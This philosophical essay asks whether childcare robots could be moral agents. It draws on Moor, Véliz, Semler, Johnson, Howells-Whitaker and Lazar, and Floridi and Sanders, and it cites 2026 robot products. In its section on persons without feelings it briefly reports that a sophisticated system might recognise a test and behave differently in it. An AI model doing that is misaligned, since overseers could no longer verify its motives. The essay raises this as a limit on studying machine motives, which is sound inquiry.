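# Moral Agency in Social Robots and Ethical Decisions in Childcare

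## What does it mean to call a childcare robot a moral agent?

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch. Companies sell them to families as companions and tutors for children, and a few companies now talk about babysitting. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a machine could be a moral agent, meaning a being whose own actions can be right or wrong, not only useful or harmful. The question matters in practice for childcare because looking after a child consists largely of small decisions about what is good for someone who cannot yet judge it for herself. Amanda Sharkey (2017) points out in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that a robot minding children would have to decide when to stop a child from doing something and when to encourage her.

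Suppose a robot is looking after a four-year-old while her parents are out. She has watched the one cartoon they allow before bed, and she asks for another. The robot can play it, refuse, offer a story instead or call her parents. It plays the cartoon, and the child falls asleep an hour late and spends the next morning in tears.

Suppose a childcare robot lets a child stay up ten minutes past her bedtime. The robot at least partly caused the late night, though a television with a stuck button would have caused it just as well. Whether the robot chose well depends on the evening. Ten more minutes may have been the kindest option if the child was frightened by thunder, but it was a poor one if she was overtired and bargaining. The choice may also not have been the robot's own. If an engineer programmed it to give in after the third request, or the parents ticked a box for flexible bedtimes,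 the choice looks more like theirs. There is also the question of whether anybody can blame the robot, that is, demand that it answer for what it did.

### Causing, choosing and answering for it

That last question is about moral responsibility. A morally responsible being is a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from causal responsibility with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame. Young children can also cause things without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. If the four-year-old had found the remote control and started the cartoon herself, she would have caused her own late night, but nobody would have held her to account as they would a babysitter.

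Whether an action is a person's own may also be a separate question from whether she can be blamed for it. On the philosopher Gary Watson's view, as the encyclopedia describes it, an action is attributable to a person when it comes from her values and so shows something about what she cares for. Holding her accountable also involves making demands of her and responding adversely when she fails to meet them. This raises a question of fairness, because someone whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to respect a standard may have acted from her own values and still deserve milder blame. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, reject the distinction and hold that people can properly be blamed for actions that reflect their own judgement. A robot with something that counted as values would therefore be blameworthy on Scanlon's view but might not be on Watson's.

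In a machine, moral competence means the abilities needed to recognise, judge, act on and discuss moral norms, whether or not the machine is a moral agent. Many philosophers think people need some such competence to be responsible for their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, who is raised by a sadistic dictator and becomes the same sort of tyrant as his father. JoJo does exactly what he wants to do but cannot see that it is wrong, and Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. A robot could have the competence JoJo lacks, reliably judging when a child should not watch a second cartoon, but have no wants at all.

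The child in the example is a moral patient, meaning that she can be wronged, whether or not she can do wrong. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's phrase to describe a moral patient as mattering morally "in its own right, for its own sake". A treasured teddy bear matters too, but for the child's sake. Whether a robot could be a moral patient is a separate question from whether it could be a moral agent. According to the research that *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews, people attribute a moderate degree of moral agency to AI systems but very little patiency. In one of the studies, participants placed robots further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers. These findings describe people's attitudes and don't settle whether robots could be agents or patients.

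Some writers use "moral agent" more narrowly, to mean anyone a society should hold to account. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that if accountability exists to maintain or improve a society, only humans should count as moral agents. This disagreement is partly about how to define the term. The narrow definition excludes the bedtime robot, while the wider one leaves open whether the robot's choice could be its own. Engineers who work on machine ethics also use the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine built to take moral considerations into account. Such a machine may or may not be a moral agent in either of these senses.

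### What kind of machine is in charge

Nyholm and colleagues (2023) report in *Social Robots and Society* that a robot is usually defined as an embodied machine with sensors, which receive information about its surroundings, and actuators, which let it act on those surroundings to perform a task. A vacuum cleaner that steers around furniture qualifies, even though it looks nothing like a person. A social robot can also interact with people in interpersonal ways. Paro, for example, is a robot seal that responds to people around it and that some people find soothing. Only some social robots are humanoid, meaning that they look and behave like humans. A plush toy that talks but cannot move is a borderline case, which raises most of the questions about what a machine should say to a child but few of those about how it should physically act.

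Not every robot contains artificial intelligence. Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that typical industrial robots follow a fixed script with minimal sensory input and no learning. A childcare robot could work like that, but the newer ones increasingly learn from data, and three terms help to describe how. An objective is the quantity that a machine is built or trained to increase, such as the number of minutes a child plays with it. A reward is a score that the machine receives after it acts during training, which makes high-scoring actions more likely in future. A language model is a program that uses patterns from a huge amount of human writing to compute which words are most likely to come next in a text, and it supplies the conversation in most of the new talking toys. Nyholm and colleagues stress how much this differs from a human conversation partner, who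 has intentions and plans and can take on obligations. When a toy with a language model tells a child "I promise we'll watch it tomorrow", the words are a plausible continuation of the conversation, but it is an open question whether anything in the toy will act to keep the promise.

An objective can also be bad. If a designer trains a robot to make a child smile at half past seven in the evening, the training will push it towards allowing a second cartoon, regardless of how the child feels the next morning.

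### Moor's four kinds

The Dartmouth philosopher James Moor devised a widely used way of sorting such machines. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he defines the weakest kind, the ethical impact agent, as anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. A projector that throws cartoons onto the bedroom ceiling whenever a child taps it also belongs here, because it can soothe her or keep her awake.

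An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and limits daily withdrawals, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is close. Similarly, a childcare robot might turn off its screen after one cartoon at bedtime, whatever the child says. A designer or parent set that limit to protect the child's sleep, and the robot applies it the same way even on the night of a thunderstorm. Such designs can also go wrong without anyone changing them. Moor describes a program with the millennium bug, which handled dates correctly until 2000 and incorrectly afterwards. Similarly, a bedtime lock whose clock failed to go forward in spring would work all winter but let the child stay up an extra hour all summer. Unethical behaviour can also be built in. Moor's example is a computer infected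 to send spam, and another would be a toy designed to plead with a child each time she put it down.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In the bedroom, such a robot would take account of the thunder, the parents' rule, the child's tiredness, and the likelihood that she wants comfort more than a cartoon. It might settle on a short story with the light on, and it could tell the parents why. Moor calls this acting "from ethics", whereas the lock only acts in accordance with ethics. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the same essay, Moor (2007) calls such a robot futuristic and allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

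Full ethical agents make such judgements too, and they also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts and aims that are about something) and free will. The clearest example is a normal adult human, here the babysitter. If she plays the second cartoon, the parents can ask her what she was thinking and expect an answer that is really hers. Moor did not expect robots to become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if at all, and he thought research should aim at the explicit kind. As for blame, he proposed that people hold the lesser machines "causally responsible" and repair them. That seems right for the projector and the lock, though this sense of "responsible" is weaker than the one parents use when they blame a babysitter.

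Real machines are hard to place on this scale. Alan Winfield and colleagues built what they called a minimally ethical robot. It predicts the paths of other robots, which stand in for humans, and moves to block them before they reach a hole in the floor. One could call it an explicit ethical agent because it compares the consequences of possible actions. Sharkey thinks it belongs nearer the cash machine because it handles one situation, uses preferences set by its programmers, and cannot justify what it does. She also objects more broadly that researchers call robots "ethical" when their behaviour has more to do with safety than with morality. The same objection would apply to calling a childcare robot ethical because it keeps a toddler away from the stairs.

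Moor suggested that a tester could tell whether a robot had become competent by comparing its decisions with those of good human decision-makers or by asking it for justifications. Because humans often disagree about ethics, he expected the justifications to be more credible evidence. Language models have made justifications much weaker evidence than they seemed in 2009, since a model can argue persuasively both for and against giving a frightened child ten more minutes. A tester needs to know whether the considerations in the robot's justification played any part in its starting the cartoon.

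Even if the robot were competent, it might not be the one who should decide. Moor imagines a machine perfectly able to choose a person's next meal and notes that she would probably, and justifiably, prefer to choose for herself. The four-year-old has little or no such right to choose; adults overrule her about supper and bedtime every day. Her parents have the authority to do so, and a robot could have it only if they could hand it over and were right to do so.

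### What childcare machines do

Childcare robots available around 2010 mostly monitored children. *The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) describes PaPeRo, a small robot from the Japanese company NEC with cameras in its eyes that sent pictures of the child to a parent's computer or mobile phone. If the child wandered out of view, the parent could steer the robot to find her. Children carried ultrasonic sensors with unique signatures so that the robot could locate and distinguish several of them at once. Some robots of the period also alerted an adult when a child crossed a preset boundary. In Moor's terms, this boundary alarm is the simplest kind of implicit ethical agent. A human still made every decision that needed judgement, and the Sharkeys remark that this rather defeats the purpose of a mechanical carer.

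The Hello Kitty robot of the same years could turn its head, wave its arms, recognise faces and voices, call children by name and chat a little, but it could not move about. Its marketers still recommended it to people without much time to spend with their child. Sharkey and Sharkey kept copies of customer reviews in which parents appeared to follow this advice; one mother wrote that the robot kept her 18-month-old occupied for hours. They could not authenticate the reviews and noted that nobody was yet promoting robots for total childcare.

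By 2026, marketing for childcare robots had shifted from monitoring children to keeping them company. China Daily's *AI unlocks new future in parenting behavior* (2026) describes a consumer technology fair in Shanghai in October, where exhibitors showed AiMe, a robot for children aged three to eight. AiMe went on sale in August with the backing of the electronics company TCL. It has visual recognition, movement tracking and modules for music and role-play, and is meant to encourage good habits and build character. TCL's marketing manager spoke of relieving exhausted parents. Babycare, which also exhibited, puts language models into plush toys, and its account manager said that what used to be just a toy could now be a child's companion. The article gives a ministry figure of 24.6 billion yuan for the Chinese AI toy market in 2024 and a likely 29 billion for 2025.

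The Italian news site TGCOM24 presents a home robot called the OlloNi SS1 as a babysitter that already knows a child's preferences, moods and routines. It moves around the house by itself, reminds a child to take a break from studying, approaches anyone who seems unusually quiet, and records the day for parents to review. If it works as described, it does more unprompted than PaPeRo did. But the article reports no test of whether the robot identifies a child's mood correctly or what it does when it is wrong. The SS1 can also only manage slopes of up to 3.5 degrees, so it presumably cannot follow a child upstairs.

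None of these reports describes a product making a decision like the one about the cartoon. The break reminder could be a timer, and character building could mean a human editor's selection of stories with morals. Moving on its own and conversing through a language model are advances on the Hello Kitty robot, but a machine could do both and still be an implicit ethical agent, or just an impact agent.

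On 25 October 2026, the California company Faraday Future walked a life-sized humanoid robot through Brooklyn Bridge Park in New York, where it danced with visitors and sang to children. The company is exploring roles for the robot as a babysitter, teacher and companion, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). Chief technology officer Hong Rao said he wanted it to learn to interact with humans and nurture them, but he was operating it by remote control as he spoke. Mint's *AI robot that could become your child's babysitter spotted mingling with people* (2026) notes that the original newspaper report did not establish whether the robot could care for children independently. More usefully, Moise (2026), in *Un robot AI de 89.000 de dolari învață de la oameni*, points out that singing to children in a park, with adults all round, is no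 evidence that a machine can recognise a danger or cope with something unforeseen.

Faraday Future expects its first new robot to leave the production line in February 2027, but cautions that the timetable may change. The machine in the park was an ethical impact agent because it had ethical consequences, at least in that some children enjoyed it. But if one of them had asked for another song, Rao would have made the decision, judging by these reports.

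## Does a moral agent need consciousness, feelings or intentions of its own?

Suppose a childcare robot works without a remote operator. A four-year-old wakes at two in the morning, crying after a nightmare. The robot comes to her bed, turns on the lamp, talks to her quietly and stays until she falls asleep. It feels no concern for her, because it feels nothing. Many philosophers would say that for this reason, or a closely related one, the robot is not a moral agent, however well it responded.

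Most arguments that robots are not moral agents claim that a moral agent must have some inner feature and that robots lack it. Philosophers have proposed consciousness, intentions, the ability to act for reasons, and emotion as that feature. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to show that a moral agent can do without the feature or that a robot could have it. Each feature needs its own test, since a robot might have intentions in some useful sense and still have no emotions.

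### Consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that thing. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma (2009) starts from two conditions that he thinks most philosophers accept. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, which rules out someone made helplessly angry by a drug that an attacker injected. It must also know right from wrong, which for Himma means understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases.

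Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that both conditions presuppose consciousness, though neither mentions it. His main reason is that moral agents are accountable, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. It would therefore be pointless to scold the robot if it had left the child to cry.

The pointlessness of scolding a robot doesn't settle whether it can deserve blame. Whether it is worth praising someone and whether she deserves praise are different questions. A firefighter who died in a rescue can deserve a medal although she will never be proud of it. She was conscious when she earned it, so the example doesn't prove that an agent with no experiences could deserve anything.

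In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) imagines zombies doing the things that people praise and blame each other for. They give to charity and betray their friends, but they take no joy in saving a life and feel no guilt about ending one. She thinks algorithms are already a little like this, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail and feel nothing about it.

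According to Véliz, a being that cannot feel could not be a moral agent because it would not understand what it was doing. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like. One need not have felt every kind of pain; a woman who has never given birth can sympathise with another in labour. But a being that has never felt anything has no such experience to draw on, and its "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. Véliz therefore merges Moor's explicit and full ethical agents into one kind. She holds that only a sentient being, one able to feel pleasure and pain, could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them.

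Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent does not need conscious experience. She imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, who can give it any capacity except consciousness. Semler thinks a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why things are right or wrong, and she argues that the robot could meet all four requirements. She claims only that such a robot is possible, and she does not think that cash machines or simple chatbots qualify as moral agents.

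Semler disagrees with Véliz mainly about understanding. Semler separates knowing what pain feels like from knowing about pain, for example that those who feel it want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and that it changes how people act. People use the second kind of knowledge when somebody else is in pain. They can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what it is like to be one. Semler also draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, for whom someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

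Véliz has a good answer to these examples, since everybody in them has felt something. Her view requires only a basic experience of pleasure and pain, which people can draw on to understand octopuses. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, and that her claim is to that extent speculative. But she replies that her opponents still have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having once felt pain would help with the rest of morality.

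That seems a fair demand for much of morality. A robot could presumably understand why it is unfair to give one twin the larger slice of cake without ever having felt unfairly treated. It is harder to be confident about the crying child, because nearly everything that matters there is how she feels. Still, the robot could know that she is terrified, how long such terror usually lasts and what tends to relieve it. So if the babysitter has something the robot lacks, it may not be information.

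Some defenders of machine agency point to corporations. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a corporation can be a moral agent, and their theories don't require it to have experiences. If a chain of nurseries adopts a policy of ignoring complaints, parents can blame both the chain and the manager. But a corporation consists of conscious people, any of whom could have felt uneasy about the policy and objected, and a robot has nobody like that inside it. Semler recognises this difference and doesn't rest her case on corporations, though she adds that if they aren't moral agents, lack of consciousness won't be the reason.

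Véliz concedes that she cannot prove the other premise, that robots are not conscious. She cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she thinks the burden of proof lies on anyone who claims that algorithms feel. She suspects that feeling depends on having a body something like ours, with a heart that beats faster when we are excited. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, discusses a similar position called the Organic view, which holds that humanoid machines built with current computing technology lack certain key properties of living organisms and are unlikely to be sentient however intelligent they become. This is a reasonable assumption about the robots now on sale, but it gives much less guidance about machines that work on different principles.

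### Intentions

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, relies on intentions instead. She sets out five conditions that behaviour has to meet before it counts as an action open to moral evaluation:

1. There is an agent with mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and these include an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
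4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks that computers can meet all of these except the first. The robot's internal states cause it to move and speak at the bedside, and this calms a frightened child. But Johnson holds that computers have no mental states. Even if one called their internal states mental, she says, computers would have no intendings to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom.

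She calls computers moral entities but not moral agents. Unlike stones, they aren't morally neutral, because people make them deliberately and for a purpose. When someone acts with a machine, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and moral evaluation should cover all three. Sharkey retells her example of a landmine. The people who designed, built and laid the mine may be far away when somebody steps on it, but they are morally responsible for the explosion. The same would be true of a mine that assessed its surroundings before it detonated, since people would have helped create the rules it followed. On this view, the company that designed the robot's soothing voice and the parents who left the robot on both contribute to the comfort that the child receives.

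Johnson is surely right about the mine, and the example shows that distance and complexity do not remove people from what their machines do. But it may not rule out moral agency for every possible machine. The babysitter also got much of her character from other people. Her parents taught her to be gentle with small children, and nobody thinks that her gentleness is therefore theirs. Patrick Hew, whose 2014 argument Sharkey also describes, tries to explain the difference. He argues that an artificial agent could deserve praise only if humans had not supplied all its rules of behaviour and all the mechanisms by which it acquires new ones. Hew thinks that machine learning does not meet this standard, because its rules for learning still come from humans. But the babysitter's rules for learning came from evolution and upbringing, and it is not obvious why a human source should matter so much.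 Johnson can reply that the babysitter is free and the robot is not. Her argument then depends on a kind of freedom that humans have and machines cannot, and philosophers have never agreed that even humans have it.

Intentions may also be less mysterious than Johnson supposes. Semler describes the standard theory of action, on which an event is an intentional action if the right sort of mental states cause it in the right way. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that having an intention is largely a matter of having a plan. If so, it need not involve any feeling. If the robot has a plan to stay until the child is asleep, that plan looks quite like an intention, because it keeps the robot from going back to its charger and leads it to try another song when one fails.

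Even if a robot has an intention, the intention might not be its own. Véliz points out that an algorithm cannot evaluate the objective it was built for and change its behaviour accordingly. A killer robot, for example, does not consider the consequences of its work and become a pacifist. Similarly, if a robot could work out how to quiet a child but could never consider whether quieting her was the right aim, its purpose would come from its designers. Since Véliz wrote this in 2021, language models have become able to sensibly discuss whether an objective, including their own, is a good one. But this discussion does not make the objective any more the robot's own unless it can change what the robot does.

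### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Suppose two babysitters comfort the same child in the same way on different nights. Anna does it because the child is frightened, while Beth does it because a camera is on the shelf and she wants the parents to hire her again. Most people would think better of Anna. Véliz quotes a principle from Nomy Arpaly that explains why: a person deserves moral praise for a right action when her reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right.

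Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a similar idea in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. They argued that even a machine that did the right thing could not do it for the right reason. Unlike Beth, who acts for selfish reasons, the machine would not act for any reason. According to Semler, they also claimed that morality cannot be turned into rules for a machine to follow, and suggested that moral judgement may require experience. Jenkins and Purves stated explicitly in a later paper with Talbot that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious.

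Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees someone struggling home with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the pain in the person's arms is only an instruction for the robot, not a *reason*, because the robot does not want to relieve the person and does not know what aching arms feel like.

Semler objects that neither paper explains why a lack of consciousness would stop something from acting for reasons. If the problem is that morality doesn't reduce to rules, that is a problem with one way of programming machines. On her account, an agent responds to moral reasons if it notices the morally relevant facts, treats them as counting for or against what it might do, and would decide differently if they were different. If an agent helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right, it is acting for a moral reason, whether or not it feels anything.

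This has the advantage that we can partly check it. Suppose the child is crying because she has earache. A robot that came because crying means something is wrong with her would try to find out what, and would call her parents. If the robot itself had frightened her, it would back away. A robot that came because the noise in the room had passed a certain level would do neither, and it would also come to offer comfort when a cartoon on television was loud enough. Responding to the child's distress therefore differs from responding to a signal that usually goes with it, and the difference does not depend on consciousness.

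But even if a robot passed every check of this kind, Véliz would still say that it was following a very elaborate instruction, because she thinks a reason is something that matters to the agent. Whether anything can matter to a being without emotions is still disputed.

### Emotion

Sharkey draws on the neurophilosopher Patricia Churchland, who grounds morality in the biology of mammals. All animals look after themselves and avoid pain. In mammals, according to Churchland, the chemistry of attachment extends this care to their young, so that a mother feels "anxious and awful" when her infant is in danger and feels pleasure when it is safe. Wider social life builds on these feelings and on the pleasure of belonging and the pain of being shunned, which lead people to adopt the standards of their group. If this is right, looking after children is close to the origin of morality, and a robot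 has none of the biology from which that care arose. Sharkey asks how a machine that cannot care about itself could care about anyone else.

This is a plausible account of where human morality comes from, but it doesn't show that nothing could become moral in another way. Sharkey thinks that whether machines could one day have emotions is a matter of belief, though she sees little tangible evidence that they ever will.

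The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Sharkey also discusses, denies that empathy is necessary for moral judgement, moral development or moral conduct. He thinks that empathy is biased and motivates people rather weakly, and that anger and disapproval play a larger part in morality. Someone can be furious about the treatment of a child without sharing the child's feelings. But Prinz also holds that moral judgement, development and motivation require emotions, so his view doesn't support moral agency in a robot that feels nothing, since it would lack anger and disapproval as well as empathy.

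Both sides appeal to psychopaths, who are often intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but show little remorse or sympathy. Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy in denying that they are full moral agents, and takes this as evidence that intelligence alone does not produce moral agency. Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so a lack of sentience would not explain why they are not full moral agents. Véliz accepts this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary and that moral emotions may be necessary too. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous, which fits her view but is far from proving it.

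The case of psychopaths doesn't establish that moral agency depends on empathy either. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. Psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy but poor at affective empathy, and she concludes that moral agency depends on the affective kind. Jeanette Kennett had earlier argued that empathy is unnecessary, because autistic people lack it and still reason morally. On Aaltola's account, autistic people have plenty of affective empathy and find cognitive empathy harder. But psychopaths also differ from other people in other ways. Prinz mentions their low levels of guilt and their indifference to punishment, and Semler adds a wide range of problems with governing their own behaviour. Any of these could explain why psychopaths fall short as moral agents. They might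 also be moral agents who fully understand what is wrong and do it anyway.

The case does show that a person can talk fluently about right and wrong without being much moved by it. Similarly, if a robot explains well why crying children need comfort, that is poor evidence that it will stay by the bed when its battery is low.

A robot needs some motive to care for a child. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that passions are also necessary. Semler answers that many followers of Hume now define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, not by how it feels. In that sense, a robot could want the child to be well. She even suggests that a robot might have more desires for other people's good than for its own, since satisfying its own would bring it no pleasure. The roboticist Ron Arkin has similarly argued that robot soldiers might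 behave better than human ones because they lack fear and frustration. A childcare robot would not lose its temper, but it would also lack the feelings that move most parents to get up for a child at night.

### Persons without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) make the most developed recent case that a moral agent does not need feelings. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with two "moral powers" is a full member of society as far as justice is concerned. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and be moved to act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what would make one's own life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, and that a machine with both would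 be a person, with claims of its own on other people, as well as a moral agent. They do not believe that any current system has these powers, or that the powers will emerge by themselves as systems improve. Engineers would have to design for them and give the machine lasting memory and commitments.

The difficult part is Rawls's requirement that people act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which is again the difference between Anna and Beth. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest Rawls worried that people who comply for strategic reasons would stop when it no longer suited them. Acting from a principle would then mean being reliably disposed to keep to it, even when that is against one's interests. A robot might pass this test, while Beth fails it if she ignores the child as soon as the camera breaks.

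They also argue that it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's motives. Immanuel Kant thought that people can never be certain even of their own. A machine may be easier to examine, because researchers can run it through thousands of simulated situations and intervene on its internal workings to see which considerations affect its decisions. The authors acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently in it.

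The point about proof is a good reply to anyone who insists on certainty, but people judge each other's motives on more than behaviour. A parent knows what it is like to hear a child cry, and knows that the babysitter has much the same kind of body and brain. She has no such grounds for attributing concern to a robot, so she can reasonably believe that the babysitter is concerned and doubt that the robot is, even if both behave identically.

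Reliability is not enough either, since the bedtime lock from the last section is as reliable as anything could be. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require an agent to understand its principles and apply them to new cases, which excludes the lock. Rawls is also hard to apply to childcare, because he was asking what citizens need if a society of people who disagree deeply is to remain just and stable. For that, it may be enough that everyone can be relied on to keep to fair terms. But a four-year-old is not negotiating terms with her carer, and she may need things from a carer that citizens do not need from each other.

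Enzo Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that searching for the right inner feature is a mistake. He treats accountability as a position someone occupies in a human practice, where others can challenge what she says, sanction her and stop taking her word for things. In his view, no capacity, conscious or otherwise, puts a language model in that position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who wrote in 2004 of a "mind-less morality", also don't require inner experience, but they conclude that machines can be moral agents.

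### The robot at the bedside

On almost all of these views, a robot built with present technology that comforts a crying child is not a moral agent. Semler and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could be a moral agent, but none of them claims that anyone has built one. The comfort may be well designed and good for the child, but people deserve the credit for it.

A future robot is a harder case, but its lack of felt concern doesn't seem decisive. If it could tell fear from earache, would stay when staying was inconvenient, and could question its own aim of getting the child back to sleep, its kindness would be its own on Semler's account. It could also do wrong, for instance by letting the child cry because it had judged that she should learn to settle herself. Véliz would say that the robot still did not understand the distress it was leaving her in. That objection has some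 force here, but it would be more persuasive if Véliz could point to a mistake that the robot was bound to make because it lacked feelings.

Semler notes that if being a moral patient requires consciousness, there could be moral agents that are not moral patients. Oddly, a robot might then have obligations to a child who has none to it. It could wrong her by frightening her, but if she kicked it, she would wrong nobody except perhaps its owner.

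Being a moral agent would not by itself make the robot a suitable carer. Semler allows that conscious agents perhaps ought to make some decisions, but she wants an argument for each case. There is at least the beginning of an argument for comforting. A child who has had a nightmare wants the monster gone, and she may also want somebody to care that she was frightened. The robot can do a lot to reassure her that the monster is gone, but it would be saying something false if it told her that it was worried about her.

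## Can behaviour, or the way people treat a robot, make it a moral agent?

If moral agency did not depend on anything inside the agent, it would matter much less whether a robot can worry about a child. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders look only at what an agent does, and argue that it can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Other philosophers look at how people treat it.

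A hypothetical robot minds a two-year-old at nap time while her father works upstairs. It can see and hear her, sing to her and ring her father's phone. At first it sang as soon as she cried, but over a few weeks it learned that she falls asleep sooner if it waits a while before singing, so it now does that. One afternoon she has a fever, and it leaves her crying for fourteen minutes.

### Choosing what to observe

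Floridi and Sanders start from a level of abstraction, which is a choice about what to observe. More exactly, it is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a defined range of values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. In their example, three people discuss what is probably a car, and each correctly describes different features of it. A buyer notices the anti-theft device and the single previous owner, a mechanic notices the replaced engine, and an economist notices the price of spare parts.

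The father, watching from the doorway, sees how long his daughter cries, when the robot sings and whether she sleeps. An engineer with access to the software can also see the waiting time stored in the robot's memory and the formula that adjusts it.

Something is an agent, at a given level, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, as when the child cries, the robot sings, and she quietens. It is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus, as the robot does when it checks on her after forty minutes of silence. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. The robot seems to meet this criterion too, because it used to sing at once and now waits.

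Whether a system is adaptable depends heavily on the level at which it is observed. Floridi and Sanders show this with Menace, a machine Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played, and if it wins he adds more of them, so it gradually stops making losing moves. An observer can see Menace adapt over a whole tournament but not in a single game. An observer who also looks inside the boxes sees beads added and removed according to a rule that never changes, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

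The same applies to the nap robot. The father has seen it become more patient over a month, while the engineer sees a number that a fixed formula raises or lowers slightly after each nap.

### From agent to moral agent

The only other condition Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency is that the agent is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, one human and one artificial, that both respond to a patient, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments. One kills the patient and the other cures her, but the description doesn't reveal which one is human. They argue that anyone who cannot tell the agents apart at this level of description should accept that both are moral agents.

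They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on the observables, and morally evil if some action violates it. The threshold is easiest to write down when the observables are numbers. Let *c* be the number of minutes the child cries before the robot responds, and let the threshold be ten. The robot is good as long as *c* is at most 10 at every nap. On the afternoon of the fever, the child cried for 14 minutes before the robot sang, so the robot is evil, but only in the sense that one of its actions violated the threshold. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and if the parents choose ten minutes of crying, the robot could respect it by frightening the child into silence.

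Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. The robot is accountable for the fourteen minutes because it was their source, but it would be responsible only if praise or blame were appropriate, and they concede that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be ridiculous. This sense of "accountable" is weaker than the everyday one, in which an accountable person owes somebody an explanation.

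### Too many moral agents

This approach counts many things as agents. Floridi and Sanders include an email filter that learns its user's preferences, a company, and a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being and revises its own criteria. Because the thermostat could harm a patient by chilling her, it would also be a moral agent under this approach.

Floridi and Sanders can easily accept that a thermostat is a moral agent, because they have already removed responsibility from the idea, though many people would take this result as proof that something has gone wrong. Their disagreement with Deborah Johnson, who calls computers moral entities but not moral agents, is therefore partly about how to use the term "moral agent". Both sides think that the nap robot can do harm that matters morally and that it does not deserve blame. However, Floridi and Sanders have not shown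 that the robot is a moral agent in the sense that its actions are right or wrong *as its own*.

A more serious problem is that a robot's moral agency seems to depend on its users' ignorance of its code. Floridi and Sanders say that a level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate for commercial software, because users cannot inspect the code. If so, a manufacturer could decide whether the nap robot is a moral agent by choosing whether to publish its code.

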